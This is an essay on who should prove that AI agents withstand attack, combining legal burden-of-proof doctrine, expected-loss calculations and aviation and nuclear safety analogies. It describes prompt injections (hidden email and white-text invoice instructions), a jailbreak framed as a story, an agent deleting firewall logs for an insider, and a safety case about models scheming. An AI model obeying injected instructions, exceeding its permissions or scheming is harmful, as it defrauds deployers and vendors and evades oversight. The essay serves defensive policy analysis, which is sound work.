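# The Burden of Proof for Robustness in Safety-Critical AI Deployment

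## What does it mean to bear the burden of proof for an AI system's robustness?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, chooses actions and carries them out through other software. Companies and public bodies connect agents to mailboxes, customer records, payment systems and industrial equipment. These connections make agents useful, but they also give outsiders a reason to attack them, since anyone who can control an agent can use whatever it has access to.

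Adversarial robustness is the degree to which an AI system keeps behaving as intended when an attacker chooses its inputs. In law, the party with the burden of proof must supply evidence for a claim and loses if the evidence falls short. For anyone about to deploy an agent, the question is whether someone must show that it will withstand attack before it gets access, or whether it keeps its access until someone shows that it won't.

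### The procurement agent

A scenario in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* makes the question concrete. The Australian Signals Directorate published this guidance in May 2026 with its Five Eyes intelligence partners in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

In the scenario, an organization has a procurement agent approve purchases and correspond with vendors on its own. To reduce friction, the organization gives it broad access to financial systems, email and the contract archive, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then breaks into a low-risk tool that the agent uses. The attacker uses the tool to gain the agent's permissions, then alters contracts and approves payments without setting off an alarm. The audit logs look normal because every action carries the identity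 of a trusted agent. Security engineers call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which a person without authority gets a program with authority to act for them.

The agencies wrote the scenario as an illustration, so it is not evidence of how often such incidents happen. It is useful because the agent has both kinds of sensitive access: it is permitted to read confidential data and to take actions that are costly or hard to reverse.

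### Attacks and accidents

An adversarial input is one designed to make an AI system misbehave. Many of the best-known examples are images. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions altered images that caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into oncoming lanes and image classifiers to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. Adversarial inputs to language models are mostly text.

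In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads, such as an email, and the system follows them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, attributes the weakness to the lack of a clear boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted data. In its example, a stranger's email contains hidden text that directs an email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. The procurement agent would face the same risk in every quotation it opens. A vendor could state, in white text on a white page, that the finance department has approved a new bank account. A clerk would not see that text, but the model would receive it with the rest of the page.

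In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, whose input gets a model to do something its developer trained or configured it to refuse. In one example from Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, the user tries to get instructions for a chemical synthesis by placing the request inside a story about a controlled laboratory.

Definitions of prompt injection vary. The Frontier Model Forum calls it "direct" prompt injection when a user types malicious text straight into the system. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two widely used security catalogues, OWASP's and MITRE's, classify jailbreaking under prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined "prompt injection", objected to blurring the two terms in a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (Willison, 2024). His definitions, reprinted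 in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, distinguish the two by what is attacked. An injection attacks an application that joins trusted and untrusted text, and a jailbreak attacks the model's own safety filters.

The distinction matters for proof because the two attacks cause harm in different ways. A prompt injection harms the deployer, or third parties such as its vendors, through the system's access. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an injection with limited effect on a tightly confined agent could lead to stolen data or unauthorized changes if the agent had broad access to files and stored passwords. A jailbreak can do harm through the output alone, since even a model with no tools can explain how to make a poison. Evidence that an agent has narrow permissions is therefore strong support for the claim that injection poses little risk, but very weak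 support for the same claim about this kind of jailbreak.

Some cases fall between the two. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. No instructions are hidden in a document, but the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

Robustness to attack also differs from robustness to accidents, meaning unusual inputs that nobody chose. A smudged scan or an invoice in two currencies may confuse the procurement agent without anyone wishing it harm. Vassilev and colleagues leave failures of this sort, such as plain inaccuracy, outside their catalogue. The difference has a simple mathematical form. Write $f$ for the system, $x$ for an input and $\ell(f(x), x)$ for the harm that results. If inputs arrive from the ordinary run of business, with distribution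 $p$, the quantity of interest is the average harm,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\ell(f(x), x)].$$

An attacker does not draw inputs from the ordinary run of business. The quantity of interest is then the worst case,

$$\max_{x \in S} \ell(f(x), x),$$

where $S$ is the set of inputs that the attacker could send. Fixing $S$ takes a threat model, a statement of what the attacker is assumed to know, want and be able to do. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a paper on AI auditing, use this maximum as one example of a requirement that an auditor might check: the system complies if the worst harm over $S$ stays at or below some limit $\eta$.

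An agent that mishandles one invoice in a million performs very well on average, but it fails a worst-case standard if that invoice can empty an account. An attacker who finds the invoice can send it repeatedly.

A long record of good performance in normal use is weak evidence that an AI system will withstand attack. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI in 2023, describes an adversary that its researchers trained against KataGo, a Go program that plays far above human level. The adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, yet it beat a superhuman version of the program in 97% of games. The paper concedes that results in Go may not carry over to other settings, but the researchers had picked the game because they expected Go programs, which are designed to resist an opponent, to be unusually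 hard to exploit.

### Four questions in one phrase

People who disagree about the burden of proof for AI often mean different things by the term. It covers who has to produce evidence, how strong that evidence must be, who loses if it is inconclusive, and what happens until the question is decided.

American courts divide the burden of proof into a burden of production and a burden of persuasion, as NY Courts' law library guide *What is burden of proof?* explains. A party with the burden of production must produce enough evidence to give a judge a rational basis for proceeding. The party with the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence is missing or inconclusive. The two burdens can fall on opposing parties. Wexler and Effron (1984), in *Burden of Proof and Cause of Action*, cite provocation in criminal law, which the defendant has to raise and the prosecution then has to disprove. A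 law on AI agents could similarly divide the burdens. It might require the company with the procurement agent to hand over all its test results, but still have the regulator lose if those results are inconclusive.

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. A plaintiff in an American civil suit usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, and a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The standard for AI systems is much less settled. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend how much risk is acceptable because it depends heavily on the application. Suppose the procurement agent's vendor spends an afternoon attacking it, an independent team spends a month, and neither gets through. The standard of proof determines whether the afternoon's testing, or the month's, is enough.

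The burden of proof matters even before a dispute is settled. Wexler and Effron imagine a driver who reaches an intersection where the signal shows red and green at once. The driver has to stop, and may go on only after making sure that the way is clear. In their words, "The green light has the burden of proof." They use the example to argue that the burden of proof has little to do with proof. It is a way of reaching decisions without any, and every burden on one side is a benefit to the other. A dispute over the procurement agent's robustness could last for months, and who bears the burden determines whether the agent can approve payments in the meantime.

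Wexler and Effron also hold that placing the burden of proof is a policy choice, even when it looks procedural. Their evidence is the history of nuisance, the legal action against a neighbor whose use of land does harm. By the early 1700s, a plaintiff in England had to prove very little. As industry grew, judges came to treat economic development as essential and demanded more of plaintiffs, which made polluters harder to stop. The judges still cited the old maxim that people must use their property so as not to harm others.

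### Who knows what, and who controls it

The developer is the organization that trains the model. It knows the training data, the internal design and the results of its own attack tests, and it can retrain the model to resist an attack it has seen. It often does not know where the model will be deployed.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a trial that exposed the resulting gap. A company under the name RobotCorp tried to build on a safety case from Google DeepMind. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. This one claimed that the model could not scheme (covertly work against the people in charge of it) in a way that could cause severe harm. But the claim covered only deployments inside Google, so RobotCorp had to design its own controls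 and make its own argument for them. The paper recommends that developers supply safety evidence for their models as components, as suppliers in other safety-critical markets do. Scheming is a different danger from attack, but a robustness claim has the same limit if the developer tests in one setting and the customer operates in another.

The deployer is the organization that puts the system to use and decides what it may access. It knows which payments the procurement agent can approve and which strangers can send the agent mail. The Frontier Model Forum says a deployer can use that knowledge to isolate the agent from other systems, cut its permissions to the minimum, watch for odd behavior and keep logs. A deployer that rents a model from a developer generally cannot inspect the model's internals, though one company may be both developer and deployer. The Forum describes agent security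 as a responsibility that developers and deployers share with tool suppliers, outside services and users. This fairly describes who can do which work, but it doesn't settle who loses if the evidence is still inconclusive after all the work is done.

A regulator can grant or refuse approval and impose penalties, but it depends on others for most of its information. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI providers keep their data, model weights and training methods private, often protected as trade secrets. The regulator may only be able to send inputs and look at outputs. Any verdict then rests on a finite sample, and a model that fails on one sample may pass on the next. The paper argues that because the regulator must prove non-compliance, these limits give providers considerable room for evasion.

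The affected public includes the vendors whose contracts the agent can alter and the employees whose messages it can read. They have the least information and no control over the system, and may learn that it exists only after a loss. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that under current safety frameworks the developer selects the categories of risk, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are sufficient. This leaves "the party whose conduct is in question" to decide which risks society should tolerate. The paper acknowledges that practice is changing, citing the European Union's code of practice, which independent experts drafted.

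### Two defaults for the same agent

The procurement agent can have access until someone shows that it is unsafe, or be denied access until someone shows that it is safe. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes AI governance as following the permissive default, in which a deployment counts as valid until something goes wrong, and contrasts it with aviation, where safety must be shown first.

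Cen and Alur express the two positions as statistical tests. Let $g(f)$ be the amount by which a system $f$ exceeds the permitted limit, so that it complies when $g(f) \le 0$. Each test has a null hypothesis, which is assumed true unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it. Under a presumption of compliance, the null hypothesis is $g(f) \le 0$, and the auditor has to find evidence against it. Under a presumption of non-compliance, the null hypothesis is $g(f) > 0$, and the company has to find the evidence. The strength of evidence needed to reject the null hypothesis corresponds to the standard of proof, and an auditor can set it high or low under either presumption.

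The choice of presumption affects how audited companies behave. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but Cen and Alur note that it does not specify a null hypothesis. If auditors presume compliance, an employer does best to release as little data as it can, because missing data can only protect it. If they presume non-compliance, the employer has a strong incentive to release data. The choice also affects what an audit can show, because a statistical test can reject its null hypothesis but cannot confirm it. Under a presumption of compliance, a clean audit of the procurement agent would mean only that nobody had shown a fault. Cen and Alur do not claim that one presumption suits every case, but they presume compliance in the rest of their analysis.

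When applied to attacks, the restrictive default becomes a presumption of vulnerability, which means assuming that a system can be made to fail until evidence shows otherwise. FAR.AI's researchers gave an empirical reason for this presumption in 2023, writing that, to the best of their knowledge, no machine learning system doing a non-trivial task had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners take a similar position, advising organizations to assume, for now, that agents "may behave unexpectedly".

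Each default risks a different loss. Suppose a month of testing turns up no successful attack on the procurement agent, but the testers cannot say whether a better team would have found one. Under the permissive default, the agent keeps approving payments, and if it has a weakness, the organization and its vendors bear the losses. Under the restrictive default, the same test results leave people approving payments by hand, and if the agent has no weakness, the organization has given up the savings for nothing.

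A deployer can grant an agent's permissions separately, so it need not apply one default to the whole agent. For example, it could let the procurement agent sort incoming quotations from the first day but require a demonstration of robustness before the agent may change a vendor's bank details.

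## Who should have to show that the system is safe?

In the early debate over testing language models for dangerous abilities, some researchers assumed that a model counts as safe if outside testers find no evidence of danger. Akash Wasil (2023) called this the wrong norm in a forum post, *Reframing the burden of proof*. Wasil wanted developers to produce evidence of safety, and a government body or government-approved reviewers to examine it. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) likewise argued that developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) should have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits.

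Both address catastrophes, up to the loss of human control over AI. A procurement agent that pays a forged invoice is a much smaller problem, and some of their arguments apply to it better than others.

### Information, cost and consent

The argument from information applies well. Wasil expected independent auditors to have less money, less expertise and less access to the newest models than the companies they audit. Bengio and colleagues doubt that governments can quickly build the expertise for reliable testing, while a developer can draw on long experience with its own system. With an agent, much of what outsiders don't know is about the setting it will work in. An outsider who attacks the procurement agent in March doesn't know which supplier portal the company will connect to it in April. As with New York's hiring audits, putting the burden on the company would also encourage it to share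 what it knows.

Another reason to place the burden on the company is that it can guard against the fraud more easily than its vendors can. It can require a phone call before any change to a vendor's bank details, whereas hundreds of vendors would each have to watch for missing payments. Courts have reasoned similarly about negligence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the tug's owner was still at fault because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. Blaming the criminal may not excuse a deployer either. In nuclear law, according to the paper, operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators' security was inadequate.

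The company keeps the savings from the agent, while vendors and employees who never agreed to the risk bear part of any loss. Bengio and colleagues warn that, without stronger rules, companies may take the rewards of AI while "leaving society to deal with the consequences". The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, similarly concludes in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) that those who put AI systems into the world should be responsible for proving that the systems perform as claimed.

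Wasil's argument from the size of the downside is harder to apply to most business agents. Wasil weighs the permanent destruction or disempowerment of humanity against a delay of some years or decades in getting the benefits of safe AI. Losses from most business agents are limited, and a company can insure against many of them. The argument applies somewhat better to an agent that runs a chemical plant.

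*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes how the burden might work. The regulator names categories of risk and sets a limit for each, and the developer has to show that its activities stay below those limits. The paper's illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. A regulator would have to add a time period, which the paper doesn't give, because a risk of 1 in 100,000 per day is about 1 in 270 per year.

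Under this scheme, the developer no longer sets the limits, but it still assembles the evidence and may also choose who audits it. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls it a conflict of interest for developers to choose their auditors. It proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that an insurer with its own capital at stake assesses the risk. Bengio and colleagues would have governments run independent tests as well, and hold developers liable if their safety claims turn out to be false.

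### The costs of caution

While a safe system waits for approval, nobody gets its benefits. The best-known evidence on this comes from American drug law. Under a 1938 statute, a manufacturer's application took effect after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stepped in. Congress reversed the default in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them outside the United States. Since then the FDA has had to refuse a drug unless there is "substantial evidence" that it works, which the statute defines as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts.

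The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and that patients had lost more than they gained. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain and found that many drugs had reached British patients first, a gap that became known as the drug lag. The law may not explain the whole decline in new drugs, since it had begun before the law passed and happened in other countries too. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge manufacturers fees to pay for more reviewers, and approval times then dropped sharply even though manufacturers still had the burden of proof. At least some of the delay had therefore come from a shortage of reviewers. A government that gave AI companies the burden of proof without hiring people to read their evidence could expect similar delays.

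Regulators also have a personal reason to be too cautious. An official who approves a drug that kills people can expect hearings and headlines. If the official refuses a drug that would have saved as many, few people connect the resulting deaths with the refusal. Likewise, a payment stolen through a procurement agent would attract more attention than the hours clerks spend typing in invoices without one. One reply is that the applicant always notices a refusal, and AI companies have the money and lawyers to contest it. Excessive caution can also cause deaths in medicine, whereas with a procurement agent it mostly costs money.

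The burden may also favor large firms. If a safety case costs $500,000, that is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and half of it for a start-up with $1 million. Bengio and colleagues would reserve the closest scrutiny for the few most powerful systems and spare small, predictable models. They also expect safety to be easier to demonstrate when a system's capabilities are limited. For agents, this solves only part of the problem, because a small model with access to the payroll can lose as much money as a large one. Scaling the burden to what the agent can access would make more sense.

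The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made a more general objection to precaution, notably in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Sunstein argues that a rule against taking risks without proof of safety gives no guidance, because refusing also carries risks. When a regulator blocks a new product, people keep using whatever the product would have replaced.

American chemicals law, for example, used to let a manufacturer start producing a new chemical if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took no action within a 90-day review period, as Toxic-Free Future's *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* explains. Congress changed that default in 2016. EPA must now find that a new chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk" before anyone may make or import it in the United States, according to a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2016). The finding has to cover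 foreseeable uses as well as intended ones, and under the U.S. Code, EPA must ignore costs when making it. Chemicals already on the market had not passed this test. An industry law firm complained in Bloomberg Environment that EPA's approach had held back more sustainable new chemicals and prolonged the sale of older, often less sustainable ones. The firm has an interest in making that claim because it works for the industry, but the effect is plausible wherever new products face a test that old ones skipped.

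The procurement agent would also replace clerks, some of whom already fall for forged emails announcing new bank details. Supporters of the burden can accept Sunstein's point by asking the deployer to show only that the agent is no easier to defraud than the clerks were. The comparison would have to allow for scale, since a message that fools one clerk might fool every copy of an agent. Some critics go further and argue that a burden nobody can meet amounts to a ban, but whether it does depends on what other evidence the deployer is allowed to offer.

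### When the default decides

The disagreement is easier to see in a simple calculation. Let $B$ be the yearly benefit of deploying an agent, $p$ the probability that an attacker compromises it during the year, and $L$ the loss if that happens. Deployment is worthwhile if

$$B > pL.$$

Suppose the procurement agent saves $200,000 a year and a compromise would cost $20 million. The break-even probability is $B/L$, or 1%. Suppose also that the available evidence only places $p$ between 0.1% and 10%.

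| Probability of compromise | Expected yearly loss | Benefit minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $20,000 | $180,000 |
| 1% | $200,000 | $0 |
| 10% | $2,000,000 | −$1,800,000 |

The evidence leaves both 0.1% and 10% as possible values of $p$, so no one can show whether $p$ is above or below 1%. The default alone therefore decides whether the agent goes into service. Under the permissive default, someone who objects to the agent has to show that $p$ is above 1%, and because they can't, the agent goes into service. Under the restrictive default, the company has to show that $p$ is below 1%, and because it can't, the agent stays out of service.

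With these numbers, the default matters only when the possible loss is between $2 million and $200 million. If a compromise could cost at most $1 million, the expected loss would be no more than $100,000, so the agent would be worth deploying even on the most pessimistic estimate. At $500 million, the expected loss would be at least $500,000, too high to justify deployment even on the most optimistic estimate. Better evidence shrinks the range where the default matters. If testers could narrow $p$ to between 0.3% and 3%, the range would be about $7 million to $67 million.

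If the company averages over the possible values of $p$ instead of adopting a default, its decision depends on how much weight it gives each value. If it treats every order of magnitude as equally likely, the average is about 2.1% and the expected loss about $430,000, so it should keep the agent out of service. If it gives a 95% chance to $p$ being 0.1% and a 5% chance to $p$ being 10%, the average is about 0.6% and the expected loss about $119,000, so it should deploy the agent. Where the evidence doesn't favor either set of weights, choosing between them amounts to choosing a default.

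The calculation so far counts everyone's losses. Suppose the company would bear only a tenth of the $20 million, with vendors and employees bearing the rest. Its break-even probability is then 10%. At a probability of 5%, it would expect to gain $100,000 a year, although the total expected loss would be $1 million, five times the benefit. This is a strong reason not to let the deployer decide alone. Making the deployer liable for the whole loss would correct its incentives only if it could pay, which a start-up with $1 million in the bank could not. If outsiders receive most of the benefit, as patients might from a hospital's agent, a company that ignored their gains would instead be too reluctant to deploy.

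### Who loses when the evidence runs out

A drug manufacturer cannot sell its drug if the evidence is inconclusive. In 1980 the US Supreme Court reached the opposite result in a case about benzene, an industrial chemical that can cause leukemia, at least at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) presumed that no exposure to a cancer-causing substance was safe unless someone clearly proved a safe level, and its policy was to set the limit as low as was feasible for industry. On that basis it cut the permitted concentration of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. According to industry testimony, exposure at the existing levels would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers.

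The Court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens wrote that OSHA had to show it was more likely than not that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million posed a significant risk. Only two other justices joined that passage. Justice Powell cast the fourth vote for the narrower holding that OSHA had exceeded its power by making industry prove a safe level. Justice Rehnquist cast the fifth vote against the limit because he thought Congress had delegated too much power.

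Stevens relied on the statute, not on a theory of who ought to have the burden. The party proposing a rule ordinarily has the burden, and although Congress had shifted it for some toxic substances, it had not done so in this statute. The case suggests that an American agency could not safely presume that AI systems are vulnerable unless Congress clearly gave it that power.

Stevens did try to keep OSHA's burden light. The agency did not need anything close to scientific certainty, and it could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. He considered a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly insignificant, but said a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling gasoline vapors significant. The agency had to find its own threshold between these two risks, which differ by a factor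 of a million.

The burden of proof still had consequences for workers. *Safety Law—Occupational Safety and Health—The Benzene Case*, a law review note, quotes Stevens as saying at oral argument, "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result." A brief from the US Department of Justice describes how the Secretary of Labor applied the ruling to cottonseed oil mills in 1985. The medical experts agreed that the dust there was more than a nuisance and unanimously recommended medical surveillance of the workers. But the Secretary found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower exposure limits would substantially reduce, which left the workers to bear the uncertainty.

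British workplace law puts the burden of proof on the employer, but generally only once a prosecution has begun. SHP (2023), a health and safety publication, explains that employers owe general duties to employees and third parties "so far as is reasonably practicable". In a prosecution for failing in such a duty, section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In 1975 a member of Parliament asked for the burden to return to the prosecution. According to Hansard (1975), the parliamentary record, the minister refused, arguing that defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty. This is the argument from information again, applied to people who faced a criminal conviction.

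A similar rule would suit AI agents in one respect, because the deployer would have to prove that it had taken every reasonable precaution, such as requiring a second approval for large payments, rather than that attackers could never control the agent. The drawback is that the money or the private records may be gone by the time a court hears the case.

The 2016 chemicals law falls between advance approval and later punishment. If EPA has too little information to judge a new chemical, it must issue an order that prohibits or limits the chemical's use to the extent necessary to protect against unreasonable risk. It can also require new testing (US Congress, *114th Congress Public Law 182*). The statute's policy section, reproduced by the Environmental Defense Fund (2016), makes manufacturers and processors responsible for developing the data, though it also says innovation should not be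 unduly impeded. But Toxic-Free Future points out that the law still doesn't require a minimum set of data for a new chemical. For AI agents, the equivalent would be to grant each permission as the evidence for it comes in. A regulator should specify the required evidence at the start, so that the restrictions do not last indefinitely.

### Dividing the burden between developer and deployer

A drug usually has one manufacturer to hold responsible, but an AI agent may have a developer and a separate deployer. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts who should deal with 24 kinds of AI risk. They ran three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. For each risk they knew about, the experts rated the responsibility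 of seven kinds of actor from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible").

Developers of general-purpose models received median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies received similar ratings for most of them. The panel generally rated deployers as moderately to highly responsible. People affected by AI received a median rating of only 2 or 3 for most risks, although the panel judged them and AI users to be the most vulnerable.

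In written comments on security and privacy, some experts disagreed with the emphasis on developers. One argued that the weakness lies in the whole AI system rather than the model, so the deployer should manage it. Another listed what a deployer controls when an AI system handles private data, including the choice of vendor, the access rules and how long to keep records. A third blamed the lack of a boundary between trusted and untrusted input, so protection has to come from outside the model and will sometimes fail. That comment supports both sides, because the flaw is in the developer's product but the deployer controls much of the available protection.

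The ratings are weak evidence about the burden of proof because the survey asked about responsibility in general, without separating who can reduce a risk, who ought to reduce it, and whose failure would cause harm. Saeri and colleagues say that the disagreements about responsibility are largely about values, which more data would not settle. They also warn that sharing responsibility among many actors can leave nobody responsible. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design but, according to the paper, did not influence the data or the analysis.

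One way to avoid that is to divide the burden according to what each party controls. For a prompt injection, the probability of compromise can be written as

$$p = a \times m \times h,$$

where $a$ is the probability that a serious attack reaches the agent during the year, $m$ the probability that the model then follows the attacker's instructions, and $h$ the probability that the harmful action goes through once the model attempts it. The developer has most influence over $m$. The deployer has most influence over $a$, by limiting who can send the agent material, and over $h$, by adding approvals and restricting permissions. It can also limit the loss $L$.

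Suppose $a$ is 50%, $m$ is 20% and $h$ is 10%, so that $p$ is 1%. The developer could reduce $p$ to 0.1% by training the model to follow only 2% of attacks. The deployer could achieve the same by having a person check payments, if that cut $h$ to 1%. Real attackers complicate this calculation, because an attacker who knows about the check will design a request to pass it.

Under this division, a developer that advertises a model as resistant to injection would have to support that claim with evidence, under a stated threat model. It would also bear the main burden for jailbreaks in which the model's output is itself dangerous, because thousands of deployers cannot each retrain the model. Saeri and colleagues make a similar point about the most severe risks, where they think deployers would act too late or on too small a scale.

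The deployer would have the burden of proof for the access it grants. If the developer's evidence about $m$ is inconclusive, the deployer would have to assume that the model follows every attack that reaches it. With $m$ at 100%, the probability of compromise in the example rises to 5% and the expected loss to $1 million, far more than the $200,000 the agent saves. But suppose the deployer limits the agent's payments and permissions so that a compromise could cost at most $1 million, and the extra work reduces the yearly savings to $150,000. The expected loss is then $50,000, and the agent is worth deploying even though nobody has shown that the model can resist an attack.

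## How do aviation and nuclear engineering presume failure?

Engineers in two older industries make pessimistic assumptions comparable to the one that a model follows every attack that reaches it. Aircraft designers assume that important parts of an airframe contain cracks. Designers of American nuclear plants assume that any one safety component can break, and that identical copies of safety software can all fail at the same moment. In both industries, the company seeking approval has to show that the aircraft or plant would survive these faults.

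### Cracks in aircraft structures

Repeated loading can crack a metal part even if no single load comes close to breaking it. Engineers call this fatigue. Designers of early airliners handled it by estimating a "safe life", the number of flights a part could make before it cracked, and having airlines replace the part before then.

In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight after repeated pressurization had cracked their cabins, killing 56 people. The two aircraft had made about 1,290 and 900 pressurized flights, although a test section of the cabin had lasted some 18,000 pressurizations. That section was unusually resistant to fatigue because engineers had overloaded it in an earlier test.

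American regulators then began to accept fail-safe structures, in which neighboring parts take up the load if one part breaks. Two later accidents exposed weaknesses in both the safe-life and fail-safe methods. In 1969 a US Air Force F-111 lost a wing after about 100 hours of flight because of a manufacturing flaw, so the calculated safe life had never applied to it. In 1977 a Boeing 707 lost part of its tail near Lusaka, Zambia, and all six people aboard died. The tail had a fail-safe design, but the backup structure could protect the airplane only for a limited time, and it gave way before anyone found the fatigue crack in the main load path.

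During the 1970s the Air Force began requiring designers to assume that flaws were present from the start. The Federal Aviation Administration opened a review of its fatigue rules in 1976 and issued guidance on the revised rules in 1978, according to its *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011). The resulting method is called damage tolerance. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Damage—tolerance and fatigue evaluation of structure* requires the manufacturer's evaluation to show that fatigue, corrosion, manufacturing defects and accidental damage will not cause a catastrophic failure during the airplane's operational life.

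The manufacturer first identifies every part whose failure could bring the airplane down, and the places in each part where damage would be most serious or hardest to detect. It then estimates the loads from gusts, landings and pressurization, using measurements from real flights where it has them. It uses analysis backed by tests to work out how fast a crack would grow and how large it could get before the structure could no longer carry the highest load expected in service. The FAA allows engineers to imitate a crack in some of these tests by cutting the metal with a fine saw. Finally, the manufacturer sets inspections that will find the crack before it reaches the critical size, and lists them in the airplane's maintenance requirements.

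### Working out an inspection interval

Fatigue cracks grow faster as they get longer. A common approximation for metals is

$$\frac{da}{dN} = k\,a^{3/2},$$

where $a$ is the length of the crack, $N$ is the number of flights, and $k$ depends on the metal and the loads. Integrating this gives the number of flights a crack takes to grow from length $a_1$ to length $a_2$:

$$N = \frac{2}{k}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{a_1}} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{a_2}}\right).$$

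As an example with invented numbers, let $k$ be 0.00004 with lengths in millimeters, so that $2/k$ is 50,000. Suppose inspectors can find a crack once it is 4 mm long, and the panel becomes too weak when the crack reaches 100 mm. The crack takes $50{,}000 \times (0.5 - 0.1)$, or 20,000 flights, to grow from 4 mm to 100 mm. An inspection every 10,000 flights therefore gives inspectors two chances to find it.

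The manufacturer must also decide when inspections start. For some structures, including those with only one load path, the FAA's rule requires the manufacturer to assume that the part left the factory with the largest probable flaw. If that flaw is 1 mm long, it reaches 100 mm after 45,000 flights. Starting inspections at half that number of flights gives the following schedule.

| Flights | Length of crack | Event |
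|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 mm | Airplane enters service with the assumed flaw |
| 22,500 | 3.3 mm | First inspection, with the crack still too small to find |
| 32,500 | 8.2 mm | Second inspection |
| 42,500 | 44 mm | Third inspection |
| 45,000 | 100 mm | Panel becomes too weak |

If each inspection has a 90% chance of finding a detectable crack, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it at both the second and third inspections is 1%. That chance would be higher if both inspections used the same faulty instrument.

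The schedule also depends on the load estimates. In this model the growth rate rises with the cube of the stress, so a stress 20% higher than expected makes the crack grow about 1.7 times as fast. The 20,000 flights shrink to fewer than 12,000, and inspectors can count on only one chance to find the crack.

### What one crack at a time left out

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large section of its upper fuselage over Hawaii, and a flight attendant died. Small cracks at many rivet holes had joined up. Engineers analyzing a single crack usually assume the metal around it is sound, but on this aircraft that metal had cracked too.

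The FAA later required manufacturers to address this kind of failure, which it calls widespread fatigue damage. One stated purpose of a 1998 rule was to ensure that such cracking would not occur during the period of service for which an airplane was designed (Federal Register, 1998). The FAA no longer lets manufacturers rely on inspections alone for structures prone to this damage. They must provide evidence from full-scale fatigue tests and set a limit on the airplane's life before which widespread cracking is unlikely. In 2007, the agency also issued damage tolerance requirements for repairs and alterations (Han and Zhang).

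The presumption has exceptions. Landing gear, for example, may be impractical to design for damage tolerance. If the manufacturer establishes that, the FAA accepts a safe life instead.

### Redundant systems in nuclear plants

A nuclear plant's protection system monitors conditions such as temperature and pressure, and shuts the reactor down if they leave the safe range. Under the single-failure criterion, the system has to keep working after any one of its components fails. A typical design has four measuring channels, any two of which can trigger a shutdown, so one broken channel cannot prevent it. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), single failures are likely to occur during the life of a plant, so its designers have to analyze their effects in advance.

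Extra channels give much less protection if they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of the four channels has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being broken when needed. A shutdown fails only if at least three are broken. If they break independently, the probability of that is about 4 in a billion. Suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that an error in their shared software disables all four. That probability is 25,000 times as large, and adding a fifth channel with the same software would not reduce it.

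Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In 1969, before safety systems used software, the US Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for it. Software made the problem harder. NRC staff say that, except for a few relatively simple designs, engineers cannot fully test digital systems or know all the ways they might fail. They also say that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these failures are.

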